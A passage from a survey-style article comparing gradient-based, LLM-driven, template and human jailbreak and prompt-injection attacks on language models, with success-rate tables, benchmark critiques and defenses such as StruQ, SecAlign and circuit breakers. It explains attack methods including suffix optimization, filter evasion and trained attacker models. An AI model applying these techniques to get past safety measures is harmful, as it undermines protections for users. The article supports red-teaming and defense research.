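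Ben-Tov and Sharif tried eight such improvements one at a time on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They optimized each suffix for one request, attached it to 100 others, and scored the answers for harm. Changing the loss function made no consistent difference. The median score rose by more than half when they replaced the standard target sentence with the beginning of an answer from a copy of the model with its refusals disabled. The model evidently wouldn't naturally write the standard opening, so some of the optimization is wasted on forcing that exact wording.

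Other changes bring ordinary text into the search. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) keeps GCG's cycle of proposing and testing swaps but replaces the gradient with a diffusion language model, which proposes candidates by filling in missing words from the context on both sides. The attacker then needs only the target's output probabilities. The prompts also remain readable, so filters that look for gibberish catch fewer of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif started the search from a handwritten instruction instead of random tokens, which more than doubled the median score, though results varied a lot from run to run.

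Their most effective change was to put the request and the suffix inside a long jailbreak template that other researchers had written by hand. As a control, they ran the template with meaningless filler in place of the optimized suffix. The filler scored 2% after a bare request and 72% inside the template. Optimizing the suffix for a single request raised the 72% by at most about 6 points.

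## Benchmark comparisons on open models

HarmBench (Mazeika et al.) tested 18 attacks, including both text and gradient attacks, against 33 models and defenses under the same rules. Gradient attacks did better on most of the open models. GCG, a gradient attack, had a higher success rate than the LLM-driven attack TAP on 14 of the 19 open models where both were run. It also beat a set of jailbreak templates from the internet on 17 of them.

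The table gives success rates in percent on HarmBench's 400 text requests. The four models are about the same size and differ mainly in their safety training.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32.5 | 65.5 | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.3 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| PEZ | 1.8 | 19.8 | 62.5 | 2.9 |
| GBDA | 1.4 | 19.0 | 62.8 | 0.2 |
| PAIR | 9.3 | 53.5 | 58.8 | 48.0 |
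| TAP | 9.3 | 51.0 | 66.5 | 60.8 |
| Human templates | 0.8 | 39.0 | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| Plain request | 0.8 | 24.3 | 65.8 | 14.2 |

A quarter of the requests ask for copyrighted text, which these models rarely reproduce under any attack, so even a very strong attack has an overall success rate of at most about 75%. GCG succeeded on 90% of the 200 standard harmful requests when tested on Vicuna.

On Llama 2, which Meta hardened with several rounds of manual red teaming, GCG leads by a wide margin and the templates work no better than plain requests. Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harm, so it complied with 66% of plain requests. PEZ and GBDA also had high scores on Zephyr, but both were slightly below that rate. The persuasion attack PAP, which rewords the requests, scored 33%, half the rate of plain requests.

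R2D2 is the one model in the table on which text attacks clearly win. Mazeika and colleagues built it from the same base model as Zephyr and trained it against GCG. A full GCG run for every training example would have taken far too long, so they kept a pool of 180 partly optimized test cases. In each round, they improved eight of them with five GCG steps, then trained the model to make GCG's target sentence less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. They also trained on ordinary chat data to keep the model useful.

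GCG's success rate falls from 69.5% on Zephyr to 5.5% on R2D2, while TAP's falls only from 66.5% to 60.8%. The contrast is sharper on the standard harmful requests, where R2D2 complied with 1% when asked plainly, none under GCG, and 76.5% under TAP. Over all 400 requests, adding a GCG suffix to a plain request made R2D2 less likely to comply, apparently because it had learned to refuse in response to the suffix itself.

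HarmBench's published averages exaggerate GCG's lead over TAP. The averages are 54.3% for GCG and 45.2% for TAP, but TAP's includes closed models such as Claude, which GCG can't run on directly. Over the 19 open models tested with both, the averages are 54% for GCG, 51% for TAP, 46% for PAIR and 34% for the templates.

### The reverse case in prompt injection

Training against suffixes left R2D2 open to ordinary text. *StruQ* (2024), a defense against prompt injection, has the opposite weakness. It separates a developer's instruction from the data it applies to with reserved markers, which a filter strips out of the data. The researchers also fine-tuned the model to ignore instructions in the data. Half of the training examples were clean. Most of the others contained one of two standard hand-written injections, either an instruction added directly to the data or one placed after a fake answer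 that made the original task look finished.

The next test of the defense used 208 tasks in which the attacker had to make the model print a particular word. The hand-crafted injection had the highest success rate of the 13 kinds tested.

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-crafted | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
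| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

A gap of more than 50 points is too large to be noise, and it is evidence against the claim that hand-crafted attacks are stronger. But the researchers gave GCG several advantages. GCG and TAP build a new injection for every task, while most of the hand-crafted attacks reuse the same text. The researchers attribute the optimized attacks' success to this tailoring. Against the defended models, 68% of TAP's injections were closely related in meaning to the task they interrupted. For example, if the task was to give directions, TAP presented the word as a signal of arrival.

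TAP writes ordinary text and makes about 100 queries per task, compared with GCG's 256,000, yet it broke the defended Mistral model 36% of the time. This suggests that a person who wrote a new injection for each task might also succeed. The closest equivalent in the test was a sample of 20 winning entries from HackAPrompt, a prompt-injection competition, which contestants had tailored to a specific instruction. All 20 failed, but their writers had never seen StruQ. The goal of printing one word also suited GCG, as it suited the optimizers tested on Meta-SecAlign.

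*SecAlign* (2024) reports the same reversal on newer versions of Mistral and Llama. StruQ stopped the hand-crafted injections, but the strongest optimized attack succeeded 27% of the time on one model and 45% on the other. The researchers attributed this to StruQ's training objective, which only makes the correct answer more likely. A language model can produce so many answers that raising the probability of one hardly affects the probability of the one the attacker wants. Their defense, SecAlign, raises the probability of the correct answer relative to the injected one, which directly lowers the injected answer's probability. Against SecAlign, the optimized attacks succeeded 1% and 8% of the time.

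SecAlign's training data contained only simple hand-written injections and no optimized suffixes. A model can therefore become much more resistant to GCG without being trained on it, at least when GCG uses its usual 20 tokens. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025) found that GCG gets stronger against both defenses with a larger token budget, and that an attack aimed at the model's attention succeeds up to 80% of the time.

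### A hand-written template with a random search

An attacker can combine a handwritten prompt with automated search. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) wrote a template by hand, tuned its rules one at a time on GPT-3.5, and left a slot for a 25-token suffix. A random search fills the slot by changing a few neighboring tokens at each step and keeping the change if the model becomes more likely to begin its answer with a chosen word of agreement. The search runs for up to 10,000 steps and needs the model's output scores but no gradients.

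The attack also used self-transfer, in which the search on a difficult request starts from a suffix that already worked on an easier one.

The table shows what each stage added, measured as the percentage of 50 requests for which a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the highest possible harm score. A dash marks a combination that the researchers didn't list or didn't need.

| Model and template | Template alone | With search | With search and self-transfer |
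|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | – | – |
| Gemma 7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| R2D2, main template | 8 | – | 12 |
| R2D2, second template | 90 | 100 | – |

How much the hand-written template contributed depends heavily on the model. On GPT-3.5, the template accounted for all of the attack's success. On both Llama models, the template achieved nothing by itself, and the attack succeeded only when the search was added. The search ran inside the template, though, so these results don't measure what the search could have done alone.

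R2D2 resisted the main template even when it was combined with a search, presumably because the model's training had taught it to refuse a request followed by a suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues then wrote a second template with an example of an unsafe answer to imitate, which reached 90% without any search. Finding this weakness required a person to change the whole approach. The second template was less effective on other models, including Llama 2, and the researchers concluded that no single method worked well enough on every target.

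Their attack searches over tokens as GCG does, but it uses no gradients and starts from text that a person wrote, so it is neither purely hand-crafted nor gradient-optimized. Papers often classify it as an optimization attack, which matters for the next result.

### Attacks under a common limit on strange text

GCG's suffixes are gibberish, and a developer could simply filter gibberish out. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, asked which attacks would be strongest if all of them had to stay under the same limit on unnatural text. They counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens. If $C$ is the number of times something occurs there, the probability that token $w_n$ follows $w_{n-1}$ is approximately

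$$P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})=\frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

(They add 1 to each pair's count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero.) Eight tokens in a row contain seven such pairs, and the perplexity of that stretch is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

A prompt breaks the limit if any stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity above 38,276. In a stretch exactly at the limit, each token has on average a 1-in-38,276 chance of following the one before it. The limit is very permissive because the researchers chose it so that 99.9% of normal text would pass, but it still stops nearly all the suffixes that ordinary GCG produces.

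They then adapted each attack to the limit. Their version of GCG, for instance, considers only replacements that pass the filter. They tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 requests from HarmBench, and gave every model the safety instructions that Meta wrote for Llama 2. The average success rates were:

| Attack | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Template with random search | 89% | 82% |
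| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The averages only partly support Boreiko and colleagues' conclusion that attacks based on discrete optimization significantly outperform recent LLM-based ones. The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which is half hand-written and uses no gradients, clearly did best. BEAST, which also searches over tokens, came last. GCG beat PAIR on nine of the ten models, but AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks, beat GCG on four. On Gemma 2 2B, AutoDAN scored 50% under the limit and GCG scored 30%.

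GCG lost only 4 points when it had to avoid the strangest token combinations, so its success doesn't depend on extreme gibberish. A filter that works well against standard GCG may therefore do little against a version built to pass it. With a stricter filter that let through 95% of normal text, the template with random search struggled to get above a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. But that filter would annoy users by blocking one ordinary message in 20, and even the permissive version rejected 29% of the test requests in German and 69% in Finnish.

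Without the limit, GCG scored 36% on Llama 2 7B but only 9% and 10% on the newer 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1. The template with random search scored at least 95% on both newer models, so they were evidently still easy to break, though not by adding a suffix to a bare request.

### Comparisons from 2026

Two papers from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model only the harmful request and asked it for 1,000 to 10,000 different prompts that might get an answer. They tried the prompts on a small open model, sampled five answers to each, and kept the prompts for which all five were harmful. The method relies on many attempts and uses no gradients or list of human tricks. The table gives success rates on HarmBench requests. Llama 3 RR is a version of Llama 3 trained to disrupt its own internal states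 when it starts to produce something harmful.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32% | 44% | 2% |
| Template with random search | 48% | 100% | 0% |
| PAIR | 34% | 66% | 22% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 36% | 62% | 26% |
| Jailbreak-Zero | 78% | 100% | 83% |

On Llama 3 RR, as on R2D2, token search has a success rate close to zero, while attacks in ordinary text still work. On closed models, Hu and colleagues report success rates of 12.5% for GCG on GPT-4o and 3% on Claude 3.5, compared with 99.5% and 96% for their own attack. But PAIR and PAP reached only 3% and 2% on Claude 3.5, so writing an attack in ordinary text does not ensure that it succeeds.

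TAO-Attack, the GCG successor, is the exception, beating PAIR and TAP by 90 percentage points or more on Llama 2. The two families of attack barely differed on the weaker models in the same test. Xu and colleagues list success rates for GCG, PAIR and TAP of 98%, 94% and 94% on Vicuna, and 92%, 90% and 92% on Mistral.

In both papers the researchers' own attack scores highest, and they may not have measured the competing attacks themselves. Xu and colleagues' Llama 2 scores for GCG, PAIR and TAP are identical to those in Andriushchenko's 2024 table, which copied them from earlier papers. The 48% that Hu and colleagues list for the template with random search matches a figure in the text of Andriushchenko's paper for the attack *without* self-transfer. The full attack scored 100%, though on different requests. Tables that seem to confirm each other independently may therefore repeat the same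 few old measurements.

### What the comparisons leave unequal

GCG builds one suffix for each request, but HarmBench scores human templates by their average success rate, which is 39% on Vicuna. An attacker would try all the templates. The published scores fit a design with five templates per request (on the 100 copyright requests, every open model's template score is a multiple of 0.2%). If so, the templates together succeeded on between 39% and 76% of the requests to Vicuna and may have matched GCG's 65.5%. On Llama 2, five templates that average 0.8% can together succeed on at most 4% of the requests, far below GCG's 32.5%.

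A study that tried a hundred templates on each request and counted a success if any of them worked would unfairly favor the templates over GCG, which is scored on only one suffix.

Developers have also seen the famous templates. HarmBench includes the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. From the earlier version to the later one, the success rate of the human templates fell from 24.5% to 2.8%, while that of plain requests rose from 21.3% to 33%. OpenAI had probably trained the later version to recognize the templates, so that adding one to a request made a refusal more likely. If OpenAI had made the model more cautious in general, both rates should have fallen.

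Computing budgets differ by orders of magnitude, and the models that write the attacks also differ in quality. Mazeika and colleagues saved money by running PAIR and TAP with Mixtral, a mid-sized open model, instead of the stronger closed models used in the original papers. They also ran PAP without its original fine-tuned rewriter, which isn't public. PAP scored 2.7% on Llama 2 7B in HarmBench. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite 46% for the original version with one attempt and 92% with ten.

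Differences in experimental setup can reverse a ranking. On Llama 3 8B, Boreiko and colleagues measured success rates of 9% for GCG and 2% for PAIR without their limit, while Hu and colleagues list 44% for GCG and 66% for PAIR. The safety instructions that Boreiko's team added probably explain some of the gap, and the choice of attacker model may explain more. Neither table is enough to determine which attack is better on Llama 3 in general.

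The judge is another source of error, especially in older papers, where it only searched for refusal phrases. When Mazeika and colleagues tested this method on human-labeled answers, it matched the labels 70% of the time. On random harmless paragraphs, which should all count as failures, it was right only 28% of the time.

*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the same concern about GCG's garbled suffixes that Chouldechova and colleagues later did, but judges' errors also make attacks in readable text look more successful. In one of the paper's examples, a human template asked Zephyr about a dangerous procedure, and the model only remarked that the instructions didn't contain the requested number. Both the search for refusal phrases and HarmBench's classifier counted this as a successful attack.

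HarmBench's classifier is still much better than a search for refusal phrases. Boreiko and colleagues labeled 2,000 answers without knowing which attack had produced them, and the classifier agreed with 92% of their labels. It missed 18% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 4% of the failures. With errors of that size, the many scores of 2% or 3% in these tables are hard to tell apart from zero.

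### When each family leads

GCG, PAIR and TAP all succeed often on models with little safety training, such as Vicuna and Mistral, and most of the differences in their success rates are too small to trust. Embedding-space attacks don't appear in any of these comparisons because they produce no text to submit. The older continuous relaxations, PEZ and GBDA, don't have the highest success rate on any model in the HarmBench table.

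GCG and its successors do better than ordinary text when the attacker has the weights and the defender has prepared mainly for human-written attacks, as with Llama 2 and StruQ. Ordinary text does better against R2D2, whose defense targets optimized suffixes, and against Llama 3 RR. The attacks a defender trained against seem to matter more than any general strength of one family. SecAlign is the main exception, because training on hand-written injections also protected it against standard GCG.

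GCG loses much of its advantage without access to the target model's weights, because its suffixes have to transfer from other models. In HarmBench, transferred suffixes scored 22% on GPT-4 Turbo and 18% on Gemini Pro, compared with 36% and 39% for TAP, which could query those models directly. Transferred suffixes scored slightly higher than TAP on the November version of GPT-3.5, at 42.5% against 39.2%. They also beat TAP on the first Claude model, but scored only 12%.

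Attacks that combine a hand-written template with a token search have succeeded on the widest range of open models, provided that someone adapts the template to the target. HarmBench uses fixed human templates, which are not adapted to each target.

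## Human red-teaming exercises and competitions

In red-teaming exercises, people attack a live model, read its response and try again, so the exercises show what people do after a first attempt fails, which HarmBench's fixed templates can't. The broadest comparison between human red-teamers and automated attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at USENIX Security 2026. They attacked 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses.

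Their complaint was that developers had tested these defenses on old prompts, or on generic attacks such as GCG run exactly as published. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against a particular defense. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack:

- The gradient attack was GCG.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposed a text, saw the target's response and a score, and revised its proposal over five rounds. The scores from many such sessions then updated the attacker's weights.
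- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, a second model graded the results from 1 to 10, and an evolutionary algorithm chose which ones to build on.
- The human attack was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Not every attack was run on every defense. The table shows which attacks were used on each defense and how often the automated ones succeeded. In the results for the search attacks, each defense protects Gemini 2.5 Pro, except Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

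| Defense | How it works | Attacks used | Automated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters | People, search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | People, search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Reinforcement learning, GCG | 98%, 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
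| StruQ | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | People, search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters with a classifier | People, search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters with a classifier | People, search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters with a classifier | People, search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters with a classifier | People, search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the model can still repeat a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
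| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | People, search | 89% |

The study never tested people and GCG against the same defense, so it can't show that people beat gradient attacks. It tested GCG only against RPO, where GCG did about as well as reinforcement learning. Its statement that expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks rests on earlier work by other groups.

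Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable and recommend working directly with text. They also couldn't have run GCG on Gemini or GPT-5, because their weights are not public. But they could have run it on Meta-SecAlign, where the best optimizers in *Claudini* later succeeded.

### The 29 shared scenarios

In the competition, participants wrote text that the organizers placed in material an AI agent would read, such as a message or a calendar entry. The text had to make the agent take a harmful action. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defense was active. Shorter successful texts earned more points. Each attempt was a single injected text with no conversation, so any advantage people had here did not come from using several turns.

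Both the participants and the search attack tried 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defense. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The search attack succeeded in 20 of the 29 (69%) within 800 queries per scenario.

The 100% is the participants' combined success rate. A scenario counted as broken if any one of them broke it, while the search ran once, from a single start. If each person had a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one of a hundred people working independently would break it 99% of the time. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would help the search considerably, because its results vary a lot between runs.

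Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best reached 75%, about two scenarios ahead of the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. Three people are too few to establish whether a skilled person is better than the search, and picking the best of the three favors the humans.

The 69% attack was LLM-driven and also used no gradients, so the comparison is between ordinary text written by people and ordinary text written by Gemini. The attack's weak results depended at least as much on the target model as on the defense. In a larger set of 80 cases, it broke undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro every time but undefended GPT-5 Mini only 75% of the time. With defenses added to GPT-5 Mini, its success rate ranged from 47% to 81%.

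The detailed human contest results cover five of the eight defenses listed for human attackers, and they look weaker than the 100% figure suggests. Most submissions failed. Against GPT-5 in one scenario, the success rate per submission was 0.0% with and without the Protect AI filter. The discrepancy may arise because the contest required the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the 100% figure ignores the user's task.

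Participants had higher success rates against some defenses than against no defense. The share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without a defense and 23.8% with PromptGuard. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so participants had probably learned what worked from the undefended version, which used the same task.

### Professional red-teamers in long conversations

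*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) is an older study and the one most often cited for a large human advantage. Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request and could send unlimited messages, and up to three people could try the same request independently. A jailbreak counted only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o accepted it.

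The table gives percentage success rates on 240 HarmBench requests. RR is the circuit-breaker model. LAT trains against disturbances in the model's internal states, and DERTA teaches the model to switch to a refusal partway through an answer. CYGNET is proprietary, and its automated scores come from its developers' own paper.

| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
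| Any of six automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0 |
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 0 |

Li and colleagues summarize this as a human success rate above 70% against defenses with reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. That summary fits LAT and CYGNET, but not RR, where people reached only about 52%, or DERTA, where the automated attacks together reached 68%. Still, people beat the combined automated attacks by 20 to 65 percentage points on the three defenses the researchers tested themselves. Judge error is unlikely to explain gaps of that size.

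This is also one of the few studies to test people and GCG against the same models, and people easily outperformed GCG. Readable English alone doesn't explain the red-teamers' advantage, since PAIR, which also writes ordinary text, did hardly better than GCG on two of the defenses and worse on DERTA.

The human red-teamers had several advantages. Most had tested at least three frontier models before release, and a successful attack took them 13 to 17 minutes on average. GCG and the other automated attacks ran with their default settings and weren't adapted to the defenses. Li and colleagues warn that the results are not "a declaration that human red teaming is superior", since the human and automated attacks differed in cost, access and the number of turns.

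The researchers also tested a model that had undergone unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge. On 43 questions, human red-teamers recovered the knowledge more often than the six automated attacks combined, by about 26 percentage points. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and spent 240 hours in total.

### The writer or the turns

The successful attacks form a public dataset of 537 conversations with 2,912 prompts, or about five prompts each. About 92% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn. The extra turns may not have been necessary, because people naturally send another message when the first one fails. Li and colleagues did not run a version in which people had only one turn.

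According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), one multi-turn attack method may beat another because it writes better prompts, decides better when to retry or change direction, or simply gets to search more. The paper's benchmark for multi-turn attacks was built to address this problem.

Automated attackers also gain from having more turns. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 35% with one turn and 86% over five. Plain repetition could account for much of this gain, even if earlier turns don't make the target more likely to comply. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Repetition would probably achieve less than that in practice, because some requests are harder than others and so attempts at the same request aren't independent.

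*MultiBreak* (2026) found that attack success rose with the number of turns, with gains of up to 44.8% in the categories where single prompts had worked least well. The single prompts came from a separate attack generator, though, so the comparison changed both the generator and the number of turns.

A fairer test presents the same attack both as a conversation and as a single prompt. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) did this and found average success rates of 24.1% for conversations and 21.0% for single prompts, but the results differed widely between models. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and some worked only as a single prompt.

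*M2S* (2025) rewrote multi-turn jailbreaks as single prompts, which worked about as well as the original conversations, and better on many models. So delivering an attack often doesn't require a long conversation, though finding the attack may, because a person uses the model's replies to work out what to write next. The single prompt is built on what that person learned.

Together with Nasr and colleagues' single-text competition, this makes it unlikely that the use of multiple turns explains all of the human advantage. How much of it multiple turns explain in Li's study is unknown.

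### Scripts and manual attempts

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found by contrast that automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones. They analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website run by the security company Dreadnode, where users try to make protected models reveal secrets or break their instructions. Users who wrote scripts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who worked by hand.

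Automation had a higher success rate than manual attacks on 25 of the 30 challenges, so its overall advantage didn't come from scripts appearing mainly on the easy ones. Some of those comparisons involve only one or two automated solutions, however. On two challenges, nobody succeeded by hand, but about half of the users with scripts succeeded.

The effort was very unequal, however, with automated sessions averaging 472.5 attempts and manual ones averaging 8. This is partly because the researchers labeled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with 10 or fewer as manual. People who write a script are also likely to be more skilled and more determined than people who type a few messages and leave. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that someone who can solve a challenge in a few minutes has no reason to automate it.

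In more than half of the "automated" cases, the same user also worked by hand. These hybrid attempts succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. The hybrid rate may be lower because users switched methods when they met harder challenges, rather than because human involvement hurts. When people succeeded by hand, they were several times faster.

The scripts could only query the target, so they couldn't compute its gradients. They sent many variations of a prompt and sometimes adjusted them based on the answers. The study is good evidence that persistence helps attackers succeed and that software is more persistent than people. It provides no evidence on whether GCG would have beaten either group.

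### Attacker models that learn

PAIR and TAP use language models that were not trained to attack. Several groups have since trained attacker models with reinforcement learning, with much stronger results.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used a common version of the method called GRPO. The attacker writes a group of prompts for one request, the target answers them, and a judge gives each answer a reward $r_i$ between 0 and 1. Each prompt then gets an advantage,

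$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four prompts earn 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, the last has an advantage of about 1.7 and the other three have about $-0.6$. If all four earn 0, there is nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore gave partial credit and also rewarded prompts for being coherent and staying on the subject.

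The table gives success rates in percent on HarmBench against GPT-4.1, the model the attackers trained against. The multi-turn attackers had up to five turns and could respond to the target's replies.

| Attacker | Turns | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 29.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Up to 5 | 37.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 33.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Up to 5 | 60.0 | 91.0 |

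Training raised success by 31 to 48 points, while extra turns added 12 to 15 points for the trained attackers, so skill at writing the prompts evidently mattered more than the format. Some of the gain from extra turns may again come from having more attempts. The best attacker also succeeded 82% to 89% of the time against three other models it had not encountered in training.

Models that were willing to attack still usually failed. A Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded only 14% of the time, and a version of GPT-4o trained to be unsafe succeeded 11.5% of the time with the same multi-turn setup. Older benchmarks may have made LLM-driven attacks look weak partly because the attacker models had no practice at attacking.

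An attacker can also learn during the attack. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter attacker 120 attempts at each request and updated its weights between rounds. Since one success is enough, the updates favored the best prompt in each round over prompts that were merely above average. This method had an average success rate of 72.4% across three attack setups and four targets. Without updates, the same attackers reached 55.9% with 120 attempts and roughly 9% with one. Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from repetition, but learning clearly raised the success rate on every target.

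These attackers are trained with gradients, but the gradients pass only through the attacker's own weights, and the target only has to return text. Gradient descent can therefore produce strong attacks on language models when it trains a model to write the prompt instead of adjusting the prompt's individual tokens. Neither study includes human attackers, so a score of 91% on GPT-4.1 doesn't show that trained models outperform people.

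### Competitions on recent frontier models

Public competitions now supply most of the large-scale data on human attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and could use both direct chat and hidden instructions. A later contest, also run by the company Gray Swan, allowed only a single injected text and required participants to make the agent hide what it had done from the user.

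*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the later contest, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Human attackers made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across the 37 scenarios that counted, or roughly 320 per scenario, and nobody succeeded in 24 of them. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, but they did so in only 35%. The successes were concentrated in scenarios where someone had found a weakness. Attackers did less well here than in the 29 shared scenarios, where the success rate was 100%, but the models differed and the need for concealment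 made this contest harder.

The attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the successful attacks collected on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues found a single template that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four different people each wrote one of the four most widely applicable templates. Because a few participants find the attacks that matter, the average participant is a poor measure of what people can do.

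Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the newest models' results on a benchmark of single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures don't separate human from automated attacks, and the distinction is blurred anyway because Gray Swan draws its test attacks from its public competitions.

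Developers are investing in both automated and human red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained by self-play. The company built it because existing red-teaming methods did not scale and its latest models had saturated the usual robustness tests. Three months later, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 for new ways to jailbreak models from leading companies.

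### People or ordinary text

The advantage seems to belong to any attacker that can propose a whole new approach, learn from the response and keep going, rather than to ordinary text or to people as such. PAIR also writes its attacks in ordinary text, but it came nowhere near the human red-teamers in Li's study. Two of the three individuals who attempted all 29 scenarios lost to Gemini. In 2024 the attackers with this ability were mostly people. Since then, automated attackers have acquired much of it through better models, training and larger budgets.

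No study here compares people, a trained attacker model and a well-tuned gradient attack on the same open model with comparable resources, so it's hard to say whether people are still ahead, or by how much.

People seem to produce more varied attacks than automated methods do. Nasr and colleagues reviewed the tactics their search attack found and noticed none that were completely new. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automated attackers settled on a narrow set of framings during training, and two techniques meant to prevent this didn't solve the problem.

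The defender's improvement was similarly narrow. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a single-turn attacker with 14 billion parameters, the model's failure rate on HarmBench fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. On "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks of the kind that Shen and colleagues collected from forums in 2023, it fell only from 39.3% to 24%.

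## Experiments that isolate why gradient attacks fall short

An attack can fail because no prompt of the permitted length would break the model, or because one exists and the search missed it. Success rates don't show which is the case. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) separated the two explanations by building test cases in which they already knew that such a prompt existed.

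Researchers took fragments of Wikipedia text and ran GPT-2, an early open model, with up to a million short token sequences in front of each one. For some fragments, the next token hardly ever changed. "Barack" nearly always led to "Obama", but when an opening bracket came just before the name, the model closed the bracket instead. The researchers picked continuations that only one in a million sequences produced, then tested whether each optimizer could find any context that produced them. Brute force had already found one for each continuation, so a score below 100% meant that the optimizer was too weak.

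The table shows the percentage of cases each method solved. In the later rows, the attacker could adjust more tokens than the known solution contained.

| Adjustable tokens | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the known solution | 100 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 times as many | 100 | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 times as many | 100 | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| 10 times as many | 100 | 30.6 | 9.5 |

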